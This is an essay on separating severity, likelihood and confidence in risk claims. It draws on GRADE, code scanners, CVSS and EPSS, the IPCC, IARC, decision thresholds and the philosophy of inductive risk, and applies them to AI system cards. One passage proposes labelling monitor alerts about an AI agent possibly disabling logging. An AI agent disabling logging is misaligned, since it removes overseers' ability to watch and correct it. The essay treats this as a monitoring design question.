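Suppose a developer randomly assigns 24 novices to work with or without a model and then gives them a virology exam. The evidence rating starts at high, drops one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, and ends at low. The outcome the developer cares about, a working pathogen, still scores 9 for importance. A reader who sees both ratings can tell that the study is weak evidence about an outcome with extreme stakes.

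GRADE also has standard wording for certainty and size of effect, which *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* reproduces. A treatment "increases" an outcome when certainty is high, "probably increases" it when certainty is moderate and "may increase" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the author writes that the effect is uncertain. The word "slightly" marks a less important benefit or harm. "Access to the model may slightly increase a novice's chance of success" would therefore mean a small effect and low certainty. Most readers won't know this code, and American intelligence analysts use "probably" for a likelihood of 55–80%, so an author who borrows the scheme should add a rating such as "(low certainty)" to the sentence.

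### Strong advice on weak evidence

A strong recommendation means that almost every well-informed patient would choose the treatment, while a weak one means that most would but a sizeable minority would not. A recommendation can be weak even when the evidence is good. High-quality trials show that patients who keep taking warfarin after a first unexplained blood clot have fewer new clots but more bleeding. Schünemann and colleagues call for only a weak recommendation here, because patients differ in how they weigh clots against bleeding.

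Sepsis is the opposite case. Nobody has run a randomised trial comparing prompt antibiotic treatment with slower treatment, so the evidence for prompt treatment is low-quality. Panels would still very probably strongly recommend it, because the benefits so clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

In general, panels should avoid strong advice when certainty is low. The GRADE group recognises five exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* (2025) describes them as situations in which a panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong:

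- A treatment might save the life of someone in mortal danger, so the panel recommends it.
- The benefit is doubtful but the harm or cost is not, as with whole-body cancer scans for healthy people, and the panel advises against it.
- Two treatments may work equally well and one is clearly safer or cheaper, so the panel recommends that one.
- Two treatments are known to work equally well but one might be more dangerous or costly, so the panel advises against that one.
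- A treatment might do catastrophic harm, and the panel advises against it.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence, much as a medical panel might advise against a treatment that could be catastrophic. But a panel using GRADE would have to print "strong recommendation" next to "low certainty", so readers would be less likely to mistake firm advice for firm evidence.

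Panels don't reliably keep to the exceptions. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* cites earlier studies in which 12% to 50% of recommendations had a strength that did not match their evidence. Some of those will have fallen under the five exceptions, so the figures overstate the number of mistakes.

### Two labels for each warning

Code scanners search source code for passages that look unsafe. Bandit, a scanner for Python, rates each finding for severity and for confidence that it is not a false alarm, and users can filter by either rating. For example, if a program builds a database query out of pieces of text, an attacker may be able to insert a command. A scanner might report this as medium severity and low confidence, because it detects the pattern but can't determine whether an outsider controls the text.

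A team can immediately fix findings rated high for both severity and confidence, and ask a programmer to look into those with high severity but low confidence. The same two labels would suit automated monitoring of AI agents. From the alert "Possible attempt to disable logging: severity high, confidence low", a supervisor knows to read the transcript before shutting anything down, but can't know this from an alert labeled only "high".

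The labels need definitions, though. In *Bandit*, a post to a Python mailing list, Bidhadar (2019) asked what separated a high-severity finding from a medium one and how the project defined confidence. A developer replied that the levels followed the risk rating of OWASP, a software-security foundation. That method combines likelihood with impact, so it doesn't explain how much confidence to place in a scanner's warning. Another participant suggested explaining the labels in the project's documentation.

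### One software flaw, two scores

Most organisations rate publicly catalogued software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. A separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will be seen trying to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an industry body, publishes both.

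The CVSS base score is not purely a measure of severity. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula for version 3, which adds a score for the damage to a score for how easy the attack is. The damage score starts from the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

A high loss counts as 0.56, so a flaw that causes a high loss on all three has an ISS of 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915. The ease of attack depends on whether the attacker needs physical access, special conditions, an account or an unwitting victim. The scorer also judges "Scope", or whether the attacker can reach beyond the broken program into other systems.

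CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in the automation program n8n, shows how much a score can depend on Scope. One provider scored it 9.9, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the American government's catalogue, later scored it 8.8. If an attacker with an ordinary account can easily exploit a flaw over a network, with high losses on all three counts, changing only the Scope rating moves the formula's score between 8.8 and 9.9.

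| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5.87 | 6.05 |
| Ease of attack | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Sum | 8.71 | 9.16 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.08 |
| Base score, rounded up | 8.8 | 9.9 |

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed what a security team would have known about this flaw on two dates after its publication on 19 December 2025. They assumed the team had time to examine only 5% of new flaws.

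| | 26 December 2025 | 18 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| EPSS probability | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| In the top 5% by CVSS? | Yes | No |
| In the top 5% by EPSS? | Yes | Yes |

A team that ranked by severity would have dropped the flaw in January, when the estimated chance of an attack was about eighteen times higher than in December. On 11 March the US cyber-security agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used.

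The 3.5% should also be reported with its time limit of 30 days. Hellsten and colleagues convert a 30-day probability p to a yearly one with 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), which turns 3.5% into about 35%. The conversion assumes that the monthly chance stays constant, which they call naive, and in this case the chance soon changed.

A single flaw is weak evidence, but larger comparisons support the same conclusion. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* examined the common policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Under that policy, a team would have to fix about half of 239,000 flaws. Attackers were active against only 6% of the flaws it fixed, though these made up 75% of all the flaws under attack. Ranking by EPSS gave roughly the same coverage for about an eighth of the work. Empirical Security helps develop EPSS and sells support for it, so an independent test is welcome.

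Martinuz and Ceravolo compared how well EPSS and CVSS pick out flaws that are later exploited. Among flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 joined CISA's list of exploited flaws in the 180 days after the team's decision about what to fix. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40, and the top 5% by CVSS included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, 11 flaws joined the list, of which the top 5% by CVSS included 4 and the top 5% by EPSS included 3. But so many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 that the CVSS result could have been between 1 and 5, depending on how ties were broken. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list were filled by breaking ties at 9.8. A team can't use a severity score to decide which flaws to fix first when thousands of them have the same score.

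EPSS misses many exploited flaws too. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 20% of exploited flaws had ever scored above 50% before CISA listed them. This is a problem for anyone who waits for a high score, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. If a hundred flaws each have a 5% chance of being exploited, attackers will exploit about five on average, even though none scored above 50%. EPSS also has no confidence label, so a team can't tell how much data supports a score of 3.5%.

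CMS, the American agency that runs Medicare, notes in its security guidance that FIRST itself warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk. Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining scores. They also describe a method from Carnegie Mellon University in which a team answers questions about current attacks, exposure and effects on safety to decide on an action instead of producing a number.

These distinctions matter more now that AI models find software flaws in bulk. According to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security's announcement of the June 2026 version, Anthropic has recommended EPSS to teams preparing for the surge in flaws. If a developer announces that its model found five hundred "critical" flaws, the word normally means a CVSS score of 9 or more. Readers still need to know how many of the flaws a person has confirmed and how many of them attackers are likely to exploit. They may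 also confuse this "critical" with OpenAI's "Critical", which is a level of model capability.

### Colour for risk, dots for confidence

The IPCC's "burning embers" diagram shows levels of climate risk and, separately, how confident the authors are in them. Each bar stands for one kind of harm, such as damage to coral reefs, and the vertical axis shows global warming. The bar changes from white through yellow and red to purple as the risk rises from undetectable to moderate, high and very high. In the IPCC's most recent assessment, one to four dots beside each colour change show the authors' confidence in its position. For example, a bar might turn from yellow to red between 1.5 and 2.5 °C, with two dots for medium confidence.

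A similar diagram for AI could put a model's level of ability on the vertical axis. Readers would then see the level at which the authors expect high risk and whether they are sure of that level. However, the colours combine severity with likelihood, and they partly reflect confidence too. The IPCC calls a risk "moderate" only when scientists have at least medium confidence that they can detect the impacts and attribute them to climate change, so white can mean either weak evidence or little danger.

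### Why IARC put bacon in the same group as tobacco

The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances and habits into four groups: carcinogenic (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) and not classifiable (3). IARC bases the grouping on the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer at all. It calls anything that can cause cancer a "cancer hazard" and uses "risk" for the probability of cancer at a given exposure. A weak carcinogen therefore belongs in Group 1 if the studies are convincing, while a potent but little-studied one may be in 2A or lower.

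On 26 October 2015, IARC (2015) announced that 22 experts, after considering more than 800 studies, had put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco and asbestos. Four days earlier, the Daily Mail had reported that health chiefs were about to rule bacon "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes", a claim that Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) judged inaccurate. The Guardian, quoted in KFF's *Consumption Of Processed Meat, Red Meat Associated With Higher Cancer Risk*, wrote that bacon, ham and sausages "rank alongside cigarettes as a major cause of cancer". Even the BMJ, a medical journal, made a mistake when Kmietowicz's *Processed meats are carcinogenic, says new review of evidence* (2015) put processed meat in the "same risk group" as cigarettes.

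Full Fact gives the lifetime chances, and Medical Xpress (2015) the yearly deaths:

| | Processed meat | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| IARC group | 1 | 1 |
| Daily amount | 50 grams | One pack |
| Cancer | Bowel | Lung |
| Baseline lifetime chance | About 6 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| Lifetime chance with the habit | About 7 in 100 | More than 20 in 100 |
| Cancer deaths a year worldwide | About 34,000 | About 1 million |

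IARC reported that each 50-gram portion of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. If 6 in 100 people would otherwise get bowel cancer, that is about one extra case per hundred people. Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day adds about nineteen cases of lung cancer per hundred smokers, and smoking causes other cancers too.

IARC's press release gave the 18% figure and quoted Kurt Straif, who led the programme, as saying that the risk to an individual "remains small". In a question-and-answer sheet by IARC (2015), he compared it to the risk of lung cancer from passive smoking, and added that it still mattered for public health because so many people eat processed meat. The headlines were still based on the group IARC had assigned to processed meat. They show that a correct number further down the page may not correct a misleading label, though they aren't evidence of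 how many readers came to fear processed meat as much as tobacco.

Critics of the announcement also attacked the evidence, which is what IARC had graded. Australia's agriculture minister called the report "a farce" and the North American Meat Institute accused IARC of having "tortured the data", according to Medical Xpress. WHO issued a clarification within days. In 2019 IARC replaced "risks" with "hazards" in the title of its series, as its *Preamble 2019* (2019) records. IARC kept the names of the groups, so "probably carcinogenic" still sounds like a likelihood, and WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) still has to explain that it isn't one.

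The death toll also depends on which outcomes an author counts. *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health interview with IARC group member Kana Wu, gives 644,000 deaths a year from diets high in processed meat, including deaths from heart disease and diabetes. That is nineteen times the figure for cancer alone.

A finding that an AI model has a dangerous capability resembles a Group 1 listing. Good tests may show beyond doubt that two models can help a novice make a toxin, even if one saves the novice an afternoon and the other replaces years of training. The developer therefore also has to report how much help the model gives, which is the equivalent of the dose.

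### Which scales cover what

None of these conventions grades all three judgements on separate scales. GRADE comes closest, because panels report the size of an effect in numbers next to their ratings of importance and certainty. Authors writing about AI could use that layout and add a probability range with a time limit.

| Convention | Severity | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | No | Seven bands | Yes, but levels undefined |
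| British intelligence yardstick and confidence ratings | No | Seven bands | High, Moderate, Low |
| IPCC likelihood and confidence scales | No | Overlapping ranges | Five levels |
| IPCC burning embers | Merged with likelihood in the colour | Merged with severity in the colour | One to four dots |
| GRADE | Importance, 1 to 9 | Numbers, without a scale of words | Four levels |
| Bandit | Low, medium, high | No | Low, medium, high |
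| CVSS base score | 0 to 10, merged with ease of attack | Ease of attack only | No |
| EPSS | No | 0 to 100% within 30 days | No |
| IARC groups | No | No | Four groups |

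## How stakes can lower the bar for action without raising the estimate

High stakes can justify acting on a low likelihood, but they don't make the likelihood any higher, although some writers argue as if they did. People insure a house against fire without expecting it to burn down, because the premium is small and the loss would be ruinous. Medical panels can use similar reasoning to give firm advice on weak evidence, and it led AI companies to adopt some safeguards in 2025 before they had shown that their models were dangerous.

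### The action threshold

Suppose a loss L will happen with probability p unless somebody takes a precaution, which costs C and prevents the loss completely. Without the precaution the expected loss is pL. With it, the cost is C whatever happens. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

The action threshold is C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs $1 million and the loss would be $1 billion, the threshold is 0.1%. A 0.2% chance of the loss is therefore enough to justify the precaution, even though there is a 99.8% chance that it will turn out to have been unnecessary. Over a thousand separate decisions of this kind, the precautions would cost $1 billion and prevent an average of $2 billion in losses.

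| | Always take the precaution | Never take it |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on precautions | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Average number of disasters | 0 | 2 |
| Average losses from disasters | Nothing | $2 billion |

In about 998 of the thousand cases, the money turns out to be unnecessary. A critic could correctly call almost any of them a false alarm, but the policy still saves a billion dollars. The spending also doesn't imply that the officials thought a disaster was likely.

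Few precautions work perfectly. If one averts only a fraction e of the expected loss, the threshold rises to C/(eL), so a precaution that halves the danger needs a likelihood of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and one that removes a tenth of it needs 1%. C also has to include what people give up, such as the medical research that a withheld AI model would have helped with. The formula counts a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same as any other dollar, so someone who particularly wants to avoid ruin will act at a lower likelihood than the formula gives.

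### When the likelihood is itself uncertain

Often nobody can give a firm figure for p. Imagine a specialist who has two accounts of a danger. She gives 90% of her belief to a reassuring account, on which the chance of disaster is 0.01%, and 10% to an alarming one, on which it is 2%. The figure to compare with the threshold is the average, weighted by her belief in each account:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.209%

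This is above 0.1%, so she should favour the precaution, even though she thinks it is probably a waste of money. If she had treated the more plausible account as certain, she would have rejected the precaution. The earlier example of the engineered pathogen raises the same difficulty, because a precaution with a threshold of 0.002% fails on the specialists' middle estimate but passes on their average.

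If she must decide now, the spread of her beliefs makes no further difference to this calculation, and an estimate of 0.209% based on long records would justify the same precaution. The spread matters when she can learn more before deciding. Acting now has an expected gain of $2.09 million minus the $1 million cost, or $1.09 million. If a quick study would reveal which account is right, she could wait and pay for the precaution only if the alarming account were true. That would give her a 10% chance of gaining $19 million, for an expected gain of $1.9 million. The study is therefore worth up to the difference, $810,000, provided that the disaster doesn't happen while she waits. If long records had already established the 0.209%, she would learn nothing from such a study. Low confidence is therefore often a reason to investigate, and it can be a reason to take a cheap, reversible precaution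 in the meantime.

Some statisticians doubt that anybody can justify such probabilities. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discusses a rule that Abraham Wald proposed for these cases, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Here the worst result is a loss of $1 million with the precaution and $1 billion without it, so Wald's rule favours the precaution however improbable the disaster is. It would still do so if the precaution cost $900 million. Jeffrey compares following the rule to playing a game against a hostile and intelligent Nature. He thinks it is far too pessimistic as a general policy, but concedes that maximum caution is sometimes wise and that nobody has explained when.

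### Rudner and Jeffrey

The threshold formula implies a division of labour in which a scientist supplies p and somebody else supplies C and L. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can work like this.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't accept hypotheses without making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner wrote that how strong it needs to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We would want very good evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion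 would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists should report the probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and has had to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough.

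Jeffrey defended the reply anyway. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants to use it on a child and a vet wants to use it on a pet monkey, and the evidence could easily be good enough for the monkey without being good enough for the child. If the scientist accepts the batch as safe, the doctor gets bad advice. If the scientist rejects it, the vet does. Setting the strictest possible standard doesn't help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the same probability. With some invented figures, the decisions come out like this:

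| | Children | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of discarding the batch | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss if it contains active virus | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Action threshold | 0.001% | 1% |
| Probability of active virus | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Decision | Discard | Use |

The readers of a system card differ in the same way. A company choosing a model to summarise its meetings and a government worried about pandemics have very different losses in mind, so the verdict "acceptably safe" can't suit both, though a probability presented with its evidence could.

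Jeffrey also explained why people mistake a decision for a belief. Someone who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break can express that degree of belief exactly by offering odds in a bet. A skater has no such option, since "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". She puts her whole weight on the ice, so she may look certain even though she isn't. In his other example, which comes from Plato, Socrates admits that he isn't altogether confident of what he has said about knowledge, but is sure that people will be better for inquiring. Jeffrey gave success an invented value of 1,000 and calculated that inquiry would be rational even if the chance that it could succeed were as low as 0.001. He added that "faith" in such a case means commitment to a course of action and doesn't require believing that the thesis is true.

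Jeffrey acknowledged that his view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that even with one it would be hard to put into practice. He also acknowledged that it bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics print Maxwell's equations without degrees of confirmation. He considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious, and replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. This reply is rather weak, because a scientist who follows his advice still has to write down a number.

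### Douglas and the rat livers

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, applies the argument to an earlier stage of research, before anyone has a probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of the livers for tumours. Three other groups of experts re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and came to different conclusions about how many of the rats had liver cancer.

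A pathologist who too readily calls doubtful slides healthy will make dioxin look safer than it is, and regulation may be too weak. One who too readily calls them cancerous may cause needless, expensive regulation. Douglas argues that a responsible pathologist has to consider which mistake would be worse, as doctors do when they admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation of the slides in the 1990s helped to weaken Maine's water-quality standards.

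Douglas gives two reasons why it may not work for the pathologist to record the doubt and carry it through to the final result. The first is that sometimes nobody knows the size of the error. For example, studies of rare cancers often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some of these diseases, and nobody has measured well by how much. The second, which comes from Rudner, is that an estimate of uncertainty is also a judgement that could be wrong. Douglas writes that, as far as she knows, Rudner's critics have not addressed this point. Jeffrey did quote it and reply, though his reply hardly refutes it.

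Betz answers in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid such value judgements by making uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully, and he offers the IPCC as an example. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not require scientists to express uncertainty as a probability. The strategy would work quite well for tests of AI models. Suppose graders read 200 transcripts and find 10 in which a model clearly helped an attacker and 30 that they can't agree on. A developer who counts the doubtful cases as harmless reports a rate of 5%, and one who counts them as harmful reports 20%. Reporting either figure alone hides the developer's choice about which error to avoid. The developer can leave that choice to the reader by reporting "between 5% and 20%, depending on 30 disputed transcripts".

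Someone still has to decide which transcripts count as disputed and how wide a range to print. A wide enough range will almost never be wrong, but it won't help anyone decide anything. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers can't avoid value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they must report their results. For example, a British intelligence analyst who has to round 22% to "highly unlikely" or "unlikely" could reasonably consider the consequences of each error before choosing.

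Other replies concern what scientists are doing when they accept a hypothesis, and for whom. *Inductive Risk* mentions Isaac Levi's distinction between accepting a hypothesis as true and acting on it, which resembles the distinction between confidence and action. John, in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, uses research on neonicotinoid pesticides to argue that arguments like Rudner's do not apply when scientists address the public, and that there are ethical and social reasons to keep such values out of public communication. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, revives Jeffrey's position using recent work on rational belief. The dispute remains open, but it matters less to someone making a risk claim than one might expect. Perhaps no report can be entirely free of judgements about which errors are worse, but a writer who states the range and the rule for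 doubtful cases lets readers undo those judgements.

In later work, Douglas argues that values can influence how much evidence a scientist requires but are not reasons to believe a hypothesis. On this view, a developer may demand unusually strong evidence before declaring a model safe, because a mistake could kill many people. Those possible deaths are not evidence that the model is dangerous. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer should say so, and can explain why it is adding safeguards anyway.

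### Do severe outcomes sound more probable?

Readers may let stakes affect how they interpret a stated likelihood even when the writer hasn't let stakes affect the estimate. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what numbers they would attach to probability words in medical scenarios. The answers depended on how common people thought a condition was and how serious it was. Serious illnesses tend to be rarer, so these two influences are hard to separate. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, therefore varied the harm an event would do without changing how common it would seem. In three studies, people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe.

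Politeness may be part of the explanation. A patient whose doctor says he will "possibly" go deaf may suspect that she is breaking bad news gently, but he has less reason to suspect this if she says he will possibly have trouble sleeping. *Tactful or doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) reports evidence for this idea. If it is right, readers could take a cautious phrase about a catastrophe as a tactful admission that it is coming.

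Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed people the chance of an event as a grid of coloured cells and asked them to estimate it. The estimates were higher when the outcome was extremely bad, but only if somebody could do something about it. Politeness can't explain this effect, because the grid gave people no words to interpret. The paper concludes that severity does not bias estimates directly. It suggests that people allow for asymmetric losses, since an estimate that is too low may do more harm than one that is too high when someone will act on it.

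A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an adviser thinks that the chance of an accident is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1% and 5%, and has to report a single figure x. Each percentage point of underestimation would do nine times as much harm as a point of overestimation. The harm is smallest when

9 × (probability that the truth is above x) = probability that the truth is below x

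The truth should therefore have a 90% chance of lying below the reported figure x, which makes x 4.6%. The middle of the adviser's range is 3%. Reporting 4.6% is a sensible way to protect a client who will act on the number without question. But if the client compares it with an action threshold, the client counts the stakes twice, because the threshold already reflects the size of the loss. With a threshold of 4%, for example, the reported figure justifies the precaution, but the adviser's actual belief doesn't. An adviser can avoid this by reporting 3% with the range and separately recommending how cautious to be.

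All these experiments used short invented scenarios, so they don't measure how much a regulator reading a long system card would be affected. But they strengthen the case for printing numbers beside probability words.

### Should people worried about AI sound certain?

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. In his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he says he thinks many people who share this fear are too timid about expressing it, especially in Washington. He argues that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat the belief accordingly. At one dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about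 superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

Soares also cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too mild, since nobody who believed everyone might die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto did not favour either reading. His better evidence is how people received a blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

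This is some evidence that influential people will listen to a frank warning. It is little evidence on whether a confident warning works better than a frank one with numbers in it, because nobody sent a comparable group a more hedged version. Soares distinguishes the content of a message from its tone, and accepts that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. Much of his advice is compatible with keeping stakes and certainty apart. A speaker who privately fears extinction but talks only about Iranian centrifuges is concealing how severe an outcome he fears. He could name that outcome and still be candid about its likelihood.

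Other campaigners go further and defend the confident tone. They argue that governments rarely act urgently on carefully qualified statements, and that only technical specialists will hold a little overconfidence against the speaker. But overconfidence may hurt the speaker more than they expect. After a confident public warning about Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong, Congress rewrote the rules for American intelligence agencies' reports.

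A low threshold for action makes the danger to credibility worse. If people issue warnings at a likelihood of 0.2%, about 998 in every 1,000 will be followed by nothing. Someone who announced each time that disaster was coming would almost always be wrong, while someone who gave a 0.2% chance and recommended a cheap precaution would have a good record, although critics might still misremember her prediction. For example, OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of worries about misinformation and similar misuse, and people still cite the delay as a failed prophecy of catastrophe. And if campaigners sound equally sure whether they privately believe 5% or 90%, officials can't judge the danger from their tone.

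However, a speaker can be much surer of a recommendation than of an outcome. Somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and somebody who puts it at 90% may be equally certain that companies should not be racing to build superintelligence, and neither needs to exaggerate to say so. But the speaker at 25% has more reason to ask how a halt would come about and what would follow it, because a badly designed halt could make matters worse in the many cases where no catastrophe would have happened. Many Iranians who confidently demanded the end of the Shah's regime did not want the government that replaced it. C in the formula may therefore be large and uncertain too.

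### Thorstad and Chappell on "nontrivial" probabilities

The probability needed to justify action approaches zero as the possible loss grows, so philosophers dispute how far a small probability can justify action. The dispute began with longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to effects on the very distant future. Some arguments for longtermism rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. If so, surviving this century could secure an enormous future. Surviving it gains much less if the risk stays high, because humanity would probably die out before long anyway.

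David Thorstad has argued that the evidence for this hypothesis is inconclusive and that it is probably false. Richard Yetter Chappell replied that to defeat the argument, a critic has to show that the hypothesis has a negligible probability, because even a 1% chance that it is true could make the expected benefit of preventing extinction enormous.

In December 2025 Thorstad objected to this way of arguing. He complained that defenders of a surprising claim, when challenged for evidence, assign it a "nontrivial" probability and then rely on the size of the stakes to make their case. The same argument could be made for the claim that a future tyrant will tie everybody up and make them listen to Christmas carols forever, which would also be very important if true. Thorstad would give that claim a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils is less far-fetched, but the versions that produce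 huge values combine several strong claims: that the risk this century is roughly 10–20%, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason to start such a combination at 1%. Assigning small probabilities repeatedly also weakens an argument, since four independent assumptions that each have a 1% chance of being true have a one in 100 million chance of all being true.

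Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1% was an illustration, and his point was that it is a mistake to find the most credible model of the future and calculate as if it were certainly correct. He agreed that the carols deserve no attention, but he finds the time of perils credible, and he denies that people who share his starting assumptions must abandon them until they have persuaded those who don't. Thorstad responded that his academic readers already understand expected value, so the real disagreement is about the probabilities.

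The specialist with two accounts of a danger helps show what Chappell and Thorstad each get right. She gave the alarming account a weight of 10%, and the precaution was worthwhile even though the other account was far more plausible, which is Chappell's point. But the precaution stops being worthwhile if the weight falls below about 4.5%, and she can't work out from how bad the disaster would be whether the right weight is 10% or 1%. For that she needs evidence about the alarming account, which is what Thorstad is asking for.

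With larger losses, even good evidence may not settle whether a precaution is worth taking. If the precaution costs $1 million and the loss is worth $10 quadrillion, the threshold is one in ten billion, and hardly anybody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is above or below that. Taken further, this reasoning leads to a principle that Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call Recklessness. For any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better. Someone who compares only expected numbers of lives saved would give up saving a million people for certain to get a one in a trillion chance of saving slightly more than 10¹⁸. Many people find this absurd, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that the alternatives are unpalatable too. Someone who rejects Recklessness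 must sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or else have circular preferences.

Arguments about AI can use less extreme numbers. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggested that a plausible credence that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI is at least one in 100,000. At that probability, the spending is worthwhile if the loss exceeds $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. Human extinction would be a far greater loss, even counting only people alive today.

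Chappell makes an even more modest case. He argues that we should allow at least a 1% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long, so the danger deserves urgent research and precautions. Some critics reject the 1% because they think current systems lack essential abilities, such as working out what they need to learn and then learning it efficiently. Others doubt that present safety research would do much good, which is a doubt about e, the fraction of the expected loss that a precaution averts. Someone could accept everything Chappell says about the danger and still share that doubt.

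## Checking a dangerous-capability claim in a system card

Developers seldom put a probability on harm in a system card. They normally report whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said that their tests had not settled whether their models had reached the threshold for biological weapons, and that they were adding safeguards anyway. Some journalists reported this as a discovery that the models were dangerous.

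To check such a claim, a reader can look for five things and ask whether each concerns severity, likelihood or confidence.

| What to find | What to ask | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What could the model do, for whom, and compared with what? | Ability, which is none of the three |
| Harm | What outcome does the developer fear, and on what scale? | Severity, and sometimes likelihood |
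| Test results | What did the model do, and under what conditions? | The evidence behind any confidence |
| Deciding results | What would rule the capability in, and what would rule it out? | Confidence |
| Decision | What did the developer do, and would other results have changed it? | Action |

### Claude Opus 4, step by step

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards meant to make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. The company gave its reasons in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

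The threshold was "CBRN-3", named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly". The definition also leaves out how many people would try and how often they would succeed, so it describes a model's ability but not the likelihood of harm.

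The size of the harm is harder to find. Anthropic withheld the details of the attacks it had in mind to avoid encouraging anyone to attempt them. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has in mind ten deaths or ten million. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit. It links "High" ability in biology to more frequent attacks with known agents, and "Critical" ability to new agents that could kill millions. The step from High to Critical therefore partly reflects more severe harm, and doesn't reflect better evidence. OpenAI also tracks only harms it considers "plausible", meaning that it can identify a causal pathway to them, but such a pathway can exist even for an event with a one in a million chance.

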